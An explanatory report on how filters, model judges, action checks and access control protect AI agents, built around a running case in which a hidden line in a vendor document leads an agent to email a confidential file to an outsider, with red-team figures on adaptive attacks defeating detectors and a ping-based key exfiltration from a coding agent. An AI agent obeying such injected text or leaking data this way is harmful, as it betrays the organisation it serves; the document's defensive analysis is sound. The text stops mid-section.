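# Runtime enforcement and access control for AI agents: what filters, compliance documents and action checks each guarantee

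## What an agent does when it acts, and what a guarantee is

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act in other systems. Companies use agents to send email, change database records, run programs and spend money, so an agent's error, or an attack on the agent, can cause a deleted table or a wrong payment. Vendors offer three kinds of safeguard. Content filters judge text. Compliance documentation describes a system and records what it does. Action-level enforcement allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. Whether one product can do all three depends on what happens inside an agent between a request and its effect, and on what people mean by a guarantee.

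### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. This request, known as a tool call, contains the name of a function and its arguments, for example `send_email` with a recipient and a body. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions and returns the results.

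*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final answer. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Until the harness condenses the history to save space, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence added early in the task remains in every later prompt.

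In most cases, the developer's own code runs between a tool call and its effect, and can inspect, change or refuse the call. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have run.

The result of a call becomes more input for the model. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness returns each result inside a message with the role "user", the same role used for the human's own messages. A label marks the block as a tool result, but the model receives the label and the content in the same stream.

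### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in data an agent reads that steers the agent to do something its user did not ask for. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it and never talks to the model. The paper showed that this worked against real products, including Microsoft Bing's GPT-4 chat.

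The weakness comes from the way a model takes its input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page deserve very different amounts of trust, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that they all end up in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works on), which the same layers process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can wrap outside text in delimiters or mark it as untrusted, and laboratories can train models to give marked text less weight. These measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that delimiters and role labels do not create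 a hard security boundary.

Databases once had a similar-looking flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a careless program pastes it into a query. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers fixed it with parameterised queries. Such a query sets the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot parse that input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates code from data, which English lacks. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

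Describing prompt injection as instructions hidden in data may be too simple, because agents often need to follow instructions in text they find while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives tool descriptions and add-on skill files as examples. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) supports the same objection with an experiment on 8,400 emails, in which the manipulative version differed from the neutral one by a single clause asserting authority and contained no wording like "ignore all instructions". Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If this objection is right, even a tool that perfectly separated instructions from data would not settle which instructions an agent should accept.

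### One document and one email

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a small case that will serve throughout. A vendor has sent a company a document, and somebody has hidden in it a line that orders the reader to send internal data to an outside address. The run then goes like this:

1. A user asks the agent to summarise the vendor's document and email the summary.
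2. The agent calls a file-reading tool on the document.
3. The tool returns the text, hidden line included.
4. The agent calls the same tool on a confidential internal file.
5. The tool returns the contents of that file.
6. The agent calls `send_email` with the outside address as recipient and the confidential contents in the body.

Each step here is ordinary on its own. The agent has permission to read files, and sending email is part of its job. The last call would be harmless if its body depended only on a public document. Palumbo and colleagues tested a version of this case on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, with a prompt that told it not to leak data. The injected text presented the request as a mandatory compliance audit, and the model sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. Five trials on one small model are not enough to estimate how often stronger models would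 comply, but they show that an instruction in the prompt does not reliably prevent leaks by itself.

Each safeguard acts at a different point in this run. A content filter is a classifier or model that scores text and flags or blocks what scores above a threshold. It would scan the vendor's document before it enters the prompt, and perhaps the outgoing email, for signs of an injected command or a leaked secret.

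Action-level enforcement is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or alters each action before it takes effect. It would hold the `send_email` call and check the sender, the recipient and, in more elaborate systems, the origin of the contents against written rules. Computer security has an older and stricter term, the reference monitor, for a check that nothing can bypass or tamper with.

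Compliance documentation is the policies, technical files, certificates, audit reports and logs that an organisation keeps to show that it meets requirements. It does not affect any of the six steps while they happen, though a policy written beforehand may forbid such an email and a log may record it afterwards.

### Detect, prevent, record, prove

Product descriptions tend to treat these jobs as one. In *From Guardrails to Governance*, Parwani (2026), a head of product for AI security, proposes a control layer that evaluates every tool call before it runs, makes all agent activity visible and generates "defensible evidence of control for audit and compliance". The proposal is reasonable, and Parwani keeps language filters separate from it. But a product can block a call, log it or be able to convince an auditor that the block always works without doing the other two.

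To *detect* is to flag something, with some rate of error. A filter that flags the vendor's document has not yet stopped anything. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, since the document may contain the hidden line while the model ignores it and writes an honest summary.

To *prevent* an effect is to stop it before it occurs. Detection becomes prevention when the harness waits for the filter's result and acts on it, and it then has the filter's error rate. Anthropic does this in some of its products with a setting called auto mode, where one set of detectors inspects tool results before the model acts on them and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Prevention does not require the model to recognize the attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts no violation when the system blocks a forbidden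 action before execution, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

To *record* is to write down what happened. A complete and accurate log entry for the sixth step does not stop the confidential file from leaving the organization, but records do help with detection later. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures may appear in the log before an attempt succeeds.

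To *prove* a claim is to give evidence that would not exist if the claim were false. Suppose the company claims that its agent has never emailed an internal file to an outsider, and produces a log with no such email in it. The log would look the same if the email had gone out by a channel the logger did not cover, or if an administrator had deleted the line. So the log is some evidence for the claim, but not proof. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely those alternatives are.

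### Error rates

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard flags or blocks. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal:

- false positive rate = harmless cases flagged or blocked ÷ all harmless cases
- attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker succeeds ÷ all attacked runs

Either number is easy to make perfect if you ignore the other. A safeguard that blocks all email reduces the attacker's success rate in the running example to zero, but it also blocks every summary the user wanted. If an agent reads a thousand harmless documents a day, even a 1% false positive rate produces about ten wrong flags, and a person has to review each one or the task fails.

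Attack success rates need a closer look at the denominator. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, which is about 3.2%; by model, the rate ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, luxuries that a real attacker seldom has, and the researchers accordingly call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the wild. (The bound is a little loose. In most scenarios an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so an agent that leaked the file and then mentioned it would not have counted.)

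An attack success rate can look very different when it is counted by scenario instead of by attempt. In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third. The rate per scenario is more relevant to someone who expects a patient attacker rather than one clumsy attack, for which the rate per attempt is the better measure.

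Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying, but their chances rise more slowly than they would if each attempt were independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments: 4.7% success at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, in which case the average describes neither kind well.

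### Two kinds of guarantee

When a vendor says that a safeguard works, the claim may rest on a rate measured on a set of test cases. The rate describes those cases, but it can be very different on others. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks typed straight into the chat and 3.77% on attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. On a third set of attacks, which Anthropic ran, the same model failed 3.1% of the time at one attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that studies of defences use different agents, attacks and success criteria, so they establish partial risk reduction but no general solution.

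A measured attack success rate of zero does not guarantee that attacks will fail. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 11 environments with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, and in none with auto mode on. The Decoder then ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if the 129 environments were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Attackers also do not sample at random. Narisetty and colleagues describe an earlier team's tests of twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the team designed attacks with the defence in mind, the success rate rose above 90% against most of them. Anthropic itself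 warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The other kind of guarantee is a conditional statement that no run violates a given rule if certain assumptions hold. For the running example, the rule might be that no email goes to an outside address when its contents depend on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor, FORGE, that enforces rules of this sort, and they state the assumptions behind its guarantee. Every relevant action must pass the check before it takes effect (complete mediation), the facts supplied to the check must be true, and the components that do the checking must work and be free from tampering. If these assumptions hold, the forbidden email does not go out, whatever the vendor's document contains and however the model interprets it. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought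 of yet, which a test set cannot include.

A check can apply its rule correctly and still let secrets out if the rule or the assumptions behind it are wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran the network command `ping` without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that `ping` performs.

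A conditional guarantee also doesn't specify how much useful work the agent can still do. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, adding FORGE's rules cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The remaining 0.9% does not by itself refute the guarantee, which covers only the actions that the rules deny. The benchmark counts every run in which the attacker succeeds, and an attacker can sometimes succeed through actions that the rules allow.

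## Content filters and model judges

A content filter's score usually comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "safe" and "unsafe". The score is a number, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the harness blocks the text. If the vendor's document in the running example scores 0.6, the harness blocks it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

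Developers usually make these classifiers by training a small language model on examples. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested four injection detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Three were versions of BERT, an older and much smaller model than the ones that run agents, and had been trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. The score therefore roughly measures how much a new text resembles known attacks, not what the agent will do after reading it.

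Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. This tradeoff gets worse the more the scores of attacks and harmless texts overlap. Prompt Guard 2's result of 0.59 on the manipulative emails described earlier summarizes its performance across all possible thresholds, so no threshold would have made it a good detector of those emails.

### Where filters sit

A filter on user input scans what a person types. Google Cloud's documentation lists Model Armor, a filtering service Google sells, as the control for scanning prompts for personal data, hate speech and prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), Google's Agent Gateway, which carries the traffic between agents, models and tools, also uses Model Armor to screen requests. An input filter is useful mainly against users who try to persuade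 the model to break its rules. In the running example, the filter would not flag the user's request for a summary, because the request is harmless.

A filter on tool results scans what the agent fetches. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that check search results, web pages, emails and files for hidden instructions before the text reaches the part of Gemini that plans the next step. In the running example, this filter would scan the vendor's document.

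An output filter scans what the model writes. Model Armor, for example, can mask personal and health data in responses. But many output filters were designed for chatbots, where only the answer leaves the system. In the running example, the secret leaves in the arguments of the `send_email` call, and the final answer to the user may be an accurate, innocuous summary. To help here, an output filter has to cover tool calls and recognise a merger plan, which, unlike a card number, has no fixed format.

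Some products apply the same techniques after the run. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, which Google offers in private preview. A lightweight statistical pass over all traffic picks out unusual sessions, and a language model examines those in depth and writes up its findings for a security team. In one example, an agent calls a stock-listing tool repeatedly until it has copied the whole catalogue. The agent triggers no error and breaks no explicit policy, but the volume and repetition of its calls make the session stand out. This is detection in the sense used earlier, because the catalogue has already been copied by the time anyone reads the finding.

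### Rare attacks and many alarms

Suppose a filter detects 95% of injections and has a false positive rate of 1%. These sound like good numbers. Suppose also that a company's agents read 100,000 tool results in some period and that 10 of them contain an injection. Then:

- injections caught: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so about 9 or 10
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

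Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is caused by an attack. On a test set where half the texts are attacks, about 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct, which is one reason filters look so much better on test sets than in use. Attacks are rare in use, so nearly all the alarms come from the enormous number of harmless texts. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

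A person who has to review every alarm will probably stop reading carefully well before the thousandth. If the harness blocks flagged text instead, the risk of disrupting the task grows over a long run. At a 1% false alarm rate, an agent that reads 20 harmless tool results has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues on AgentDojo, detectors reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 59% with Model Armor and to 39% with a detector from the company Protect AI. The Protect AI detector also redacted some of the secrets that the attacker was trying to steal, because it mistook them for attacks. The researchers had to exclude those cases when they computed its success rate.

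A second, more careful check on the flagged items can help. If it keeps 95% of the real injections and clears 99% of the false alarms, about 9 real injections and 10 false alarms remain, few enough for a person to read. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If an attacker finds text that gets past one classifier, it may well get past both, and Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors.

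### Fifty tries

The 5% of injections that the filter misses are a bigger problem if the attacker can try again. If each try has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 gets past is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. Fifty tries is not many for somebody who can send fifty emails.

The 92% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the tries are independent. If the attacker sends the same text fifty times to a filter that always gives the same text the same score, the fifty tries amount to one, and the chance of success stays at 5%. It also stays near 5% if the filter always fails in one situation out of twenty and never in the others, and the attacker is limited to a single situation. If the attacker learns from each rejection, later tries are more likely to succeed than early ones, and 92% may be too low.

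Experimental results mostly show strong dependence between tries. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against several defences on 61 AgentDojo cases. Against the detector PIGuard, the attacker succeeded in 52% of the cases within 200 tries and in 57% within 500. If every try in every case had the same independent chance of success, the 500-try figure would have been about 84%. The attacker therefore succeeds quickly in some cases but needs many more tries in others, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The 92% is best read as a warning that a 5% miss rate can be a serious weakness, not as a forecast for any particular company.

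### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Against an attacker who knows about the filter, the 5% miss rate may not apply at all.

Nasr and colleagues are the team behind the test of twelve published defences mentioned earlier, and the four detectors were among the twelve. They compared a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo with an automated attacker that could try up to 800 times per case and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try. The first three columns of results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

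| Detector | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

The paper's text reports attack success above 90% against Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, though the detailed figures are 90%, 94% and 90% respectively. PIGuard did better. It stopped the fixed attack completely but let the adaptive one through in 71% of cases, and it reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with the agent's work but stopped few attacks.

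The last column shows how much the model behind the filter matters. With no detector, GPT-5 Mini resisted the adaptive attacker in a quarter of cases, and adding Prompt Guard did not increase that share. A vendor who reports only the whole system's success rate may be crediting the filter with resistance that comes from the model's training.

These figures are a worst case for many deployments, because a real attacker does not receive the detector's confidence score. The worst case is still realistic, since an attacker can run a published detector locally and practise on it. People also succeeded with less information. In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios covering several kinds of defence, while the automated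 attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

Many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful. A detector with a threshold strict enough to flag them would also flag a good deal of normal office correspondence.

Retraining the detector on the new attacks runs into a similar difficulty. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that operate websites against pop-ups that looked ordinary but whose button led somewhere harmful, such as a false login page. It covered computer-use agents, which work from screenshots alone, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's interactive elements. A detector called WARD-2B barely helped at first. With it in place, attackers compromised the computer-use agent in 91.5% of runs, compared with 92.0% with no defence, and the browser-use agent in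 87.0%, compared with 89.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the detector further on their attack pages, and both compromise rates fell to 0%. To measure false alarms, they made harmless versions of the pop-ups, with a legitimate notice and no malicious destination. The original detector flagged 1.1% of these for each kind of agent. The retrained detector flagged 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. On harmless pop-ups from a different benchmark, retraining raised the false-alarm rate from zero to more than 40% for both agents.

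The detector had probably learned to recognise pop-ups rather than malice. The original 1.1% was also unimpressive, because a detector that almost never raises an alarm on such pages will have few false alarms. The 0% was measured on the fixed attack pages, so we can't tell from it how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it. SnapGuard, another detector in the same study, did much worse once the attacker adapted. It had held compromises to 15.9% and 24.3% on the fixed pages, mostly by checking how visually complex the page was, but they rose to 80.6% and 78.3%.

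All the agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and stronger agents might avoid more of the pop-ups without help. The choice of model affects the absolute rates more than the comparisons between detectors and between fixed and adaptive attacks.

### A model that judges actions

The filters described so far check text that might lead to a bad action. Checking the action itself seems better, but rules for every possible action are hard to write, so several companies use a language model to judge actions instead. These model judges are hard to classify because they block tool calls before the calls run, as action-level enforcement does, but decide what to block by interpreting text, as a content filter does.

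Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a language model to check an agent's tool calls. An administrator writes rules in plain English, which, according to Google Cloud's documentation, are not translated into a formal policy language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, the Agent Gateway intercepts the response and sends the call, the rules and the conversation so far to a policy engine. The language model, which runs in the engine, checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message and the tool doesn't run.

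Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that it may send quarterly results only to company addresses before the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. When the agent reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete some forecasts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

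The rule in this example applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester’s seniority". A program that compares the recipient's address with a list would not need this phrase, because claims of urgency have no effect on the comparison. Such claims can change a language model's decision, so the rule's writer has to anticipate them.

Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that the judge's verdicts come from a probabilistic model and "may vary". She advises customers to try their rules in dry-run mode before enforcing them, keep their other controls, and put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, into the agent's instructions. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming.

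In the running example, a judge of this kind would have a decent chance of stopping the leak. The user asked for an email, so the function name alone isn't suspicious, but sending a confidential file to an outside address is a poor match for "summarise the vendor's document". However, the judge's decision depends partly on the conversation, which may include the vendor's text. More context makes it easier for the judge to assess why the agent proposed a call, but it also gives the attacker a way to put instructions in the judge's input.

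Zhang and colleagues tested a similar judge, DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task before the action runs. On the fixed pages, attackers still compromised the browser-use agent in 70.4% of runs and the computer-use agent in 60.9%, clearly lower rates than with most of the detectors. Adaptive attackers raised the rates to 74.1% and 88.3%. DeAction also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, but in only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. The researchers had replaced its original judge with the same small model that ran the agents, so a better judge might reduce both successful attacks and false alarms.

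### Position and way of deciding

Google's refund demonstration has a gateway in almost the same place as the semantic policies, but it uses fixed checks instead of a language model. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a customer with a $149 order who tells a support agent to refund $10,000. The gateway sits between the agent and the systems it can affect, and its checks, which include a limit on transactions, stop the refund before it happens. The same amount in the same call always gets the same result. Google Cloud's documentation for the semantic policies includes a very similar case, where a language model applies a rule against automated refunds above $75.

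The position of a check and its way of deciding can therefore vary separately:

| | A fixed rule decides | A model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering or leaving the model | Pattern matching for card numbers and known attack phrases | Model Armor's injection screening, Prompt Guard, PIGuard |
| Proposed action, before it runs | The transaction limit in Google's refund demonstration | Semantic governance policies, DeAction |

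A check's position determines what it can stop, and its method of deciding determines what kind of guarantee it can give. A check on proposed actions can stop a payment, while a check on incoming text can only make the payment less likely. The conditional guarantee described earlier assumes that the checking components work correctly. A developer can test or even prove this for a comparison of two numbers. When a language model applies a rule written in English, there is no precise definition of working correctly, so its reliability remains a rate measured on examples, even if every action passes through it. A vendor who says that a product "blocks actions before execution" is describing only the check's position.

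Some systems use both fixed rules and a language model at the same checkpoint. In Gemini, Google inspects shell commands and file edits before they run. Fixed rules quickly pass routine operations, and a language model evaluates ambiguous or risky ones against the user's request. How far one can trust such a combination depends on which decisions the fixed rules make.

### Asking why the agent wants to act

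AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, judges actions less directly, by checking whether the agent would still propose the same call if instructions in the outside text had less influence on it.

For each proposed call, AttriGuard runs the agent a second time with the same history of earlier actions but with rewritten tool results. The rewriting turns commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The agent still gets the facts but is much less likely to follow the instruction. AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second run contains no call to the same function, and allows it if the second run contains an identical call. If the function matches but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call still fits the user's task. In the running example, the agent would read that a document mentions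 sending internal data somewhere, and would presumably see no reason to open the confidential file.

He and colleagues tested their own system, so some caution is in order. On fixed attacks it reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all four sets they tried on AgentDojo. The adaptive results are more informative:

| Model behind the agent | Defence | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 82.0% |
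| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 9.8% |

(MELON also compares two runs of the agent, PromptArmor has a language model delete injected instructions from incoming text, and MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training against injections.)

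The 6.6% figure represents four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 16%. Even so, the gap between AttriGuard and the other defences on Gemini is too large to be due to chance. Raising the attacker's limit from 200 to 500 tries produced no further successes against AttriGuard, while the success rate against MELON rose to 90%. This suggests that AttriGuard's low rate was not simply due to the attacker running out of tries.

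The researchers found that every attack succeeded because the attacker's goal could pass for a sensible part of the user's own task. In practice, the goal was always to visit a particular website. Since the agent might well visit a page that promises more information, the call survived the second run. The user's request leaves room for the attacker's goal, so it's hard to call this a mistake about why the agent acted, and a better analysis of causes would not solve the problem.

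He and colleagues also removed 62 of the benchmark's 944 attack cases, which favours their method. They excluded cases where the attack needed no tool call or where the user had told the agent to follow the untrusted text, as in "Complete the to-do list in this file". The excluded cases may be the ones that matter for an agent whose job is to work through other people's to-do lists. The researchers state that AttriGuard is "not provably robust".

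The design's limit on what the comparing model sees does seem worth copying. That model receives only the user's task, the proposed call and the alternatives from the second run. Some of the adaptive attacks contained text aimed at the defence's own models. None of these attempts worked, and He and colleagues credit the restricted view, a protection that a judge reading the whole conversation lacks.

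AttriGuard roughly tripled the average task time under attack, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama. On Llama, it also cut the share of travel tasks completed by about 20 percentage points, probably because those tasks involve up to 18 calls and each call has to pass a second run. The adaptive test used a stronger rewriting setting than the main experiments, so the low attack success rates and the headline task-completion figures come from slightly different systems. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger setting reduced task completion by only about three percentage points.

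### Why use filters at all

Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, yet they still call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence. Filters are easy to install because they need no change to the model, and small classifiers add little delay. Filters stop careless attackers, who may be the majority, and make careful ones work harder. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 tries with no detector, 22 with Model Armor and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the cases where the attacker never succeeded, so they understate the extra work a little. Needing 46 tries is little obstacle to a program that makes hundreds of attempts an hour, but an attacker who has to send 46 emails to a company that watches its alerts runs a real risk of discovery.

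Making attacks harder is only useful if something else limits the damage when one gets through. Google makes this argument for Gemini. Because "no detector catches every injection attempt", it adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses the agent may open or send information to.

The better argument for filters and judges is that some harm depends on what a text means, which fixed rules can't detect. Nobody can list every sentence that amounts to a threat, or every way to paraphrase a merger plan. Google's finance rule shows how the two kinds of check can be combined. A program can test whether a recipient's address ends in the company's domain and get it right every time. But a person or a model has to read the email to judge whether it contains unreleased quarterly results. If a company relied on the address test alone, it would have to block all email to outsiders,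 including harmless messages. Relying only on the reader would mean accepting some mistakes.

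## Access control for agents

If a content filter misses a hidden instruction in a vendor's document, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it. Access control limits what the model can do, because a file service can refuse to open a file even if an attacker has persuaded the agent to request it. Access control is decades older than AI agents, and engineers designed most of its mechanisms for people and ordinary programs.

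### Who may do what

A *principal* is an entity that can hold authority, such as a person, a program or an agent. A *resource* is something that principals act on, such as a file or a mailbox. A *permission* lets a principal perform a particular operation on a resource. *Authentication* establishes which principal sent a request, and *authorization* determines whether that principal may do what it requested. For example, an employee's badge may prove who she is without giving her access to the server room.

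An access matrix lists every permission, with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. For the running example it might look like this:

| | Vendor's document | Confidential file | Company mail service |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | read | read | send |
| Agent | read | read | send |
| Attacker | read, edit | nothing | nothing |

The matrix permits every step of the leak, so the attacker gets the contents of the confidential file without being allowed to read it. This is possible because the matrix governs each operation separately and has no entry for what the agent does with a file after reading it.

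A company with millions of files can't fill in such a table by hand, so it needs shorter descriptions. With *roles*, an administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as "support assistant", and assigns principals to it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) find roles too coarse for agents, because a support agent should have different permissions depending on the customer and the state of the ticket. With *attributes*, a rule refers to facts about the principal, the resource and the circumstances, such as a file's classification. These rules can be much more exact, but they depend on the facts being right. If the agent's own model supplies the purpose of a request, a rule that uses that purpose relies on the model it is supposed to restrain.

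A *capability* is an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it. The holder can pass on a weaker version, such as one that only allows reading. A capability can be too broad, for example if it gives access to the whole email system.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, can express a rule for the running example in a few lines:

```
permit (
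  principal == Agent::"summariser",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"vendor-documents"
)
unless { resource.classification == "confidential" };
```

The agent named "summariser" may read anything in the vendor-documents folder that isn't classified as confidential. Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits, so this agent can't read merger plans in another folder, and nobody has to write a rule against it. With only this rule for reading files, the running example stops at step 4. If a file in the folder has no classification at all, the condition produces an error. Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error, so it refuses that request too. (It would also ignore a *forbid* rule with the same error, and then a missing label could let a file through.)

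### Least privilege

Under the principle of *least privilege*, a principal gets only the permissions its task requires, but many agents start with far more. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) notes that an agent running on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can access, often including the credentials in memory. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises this practice, as well as the practices of sharing personal passwords with agents and leaving long-lived keys in configuration files. When an agent uses a person's login, the login alone doesn't show which of them acted.

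Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, describes an alternative in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Every agent gets its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both of them may do:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

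An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it runs under its own identity. It can read the queue but can change only routing and labels. An agent that manages servers usually works for a particular engineer, so it runs under that engineer's identity as well as its own. It can propose changes, but applying them requires a separate permission and the same review as a human's change.

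The intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions stops a junior employee from using an agent to read the director's files. It doesn't help in the running example, where the user and the agent are both allowed to read the confidential file, unless the company reduces the agent's permissions.

It is hard to decide how far to reduce an agent's permissions, because people want agents for tasks they haven't planned in detail. A payroll program needs the same few tables every month, but an agent told to "sort out the supplier problem" might reasonably need emails, contracts or invoices. If its permissions are too narrow, it will keep failing, and its owner will be tempted to grant everything. Besides narrowing the list of tools, Surapani and colleagues would let the system limit how much of each result goes back to the model and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

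### A token exchange, step by step

Instead of lending an agent a password, a user can delegate some authority through a *token*, a piece of data that a resource accepts as evidence of permission. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this. It separates the resource owner (here the user), the client (the agent's harness), the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the resource server (here the file service), which checks them. For the vendor's document, an exchange could go like this:

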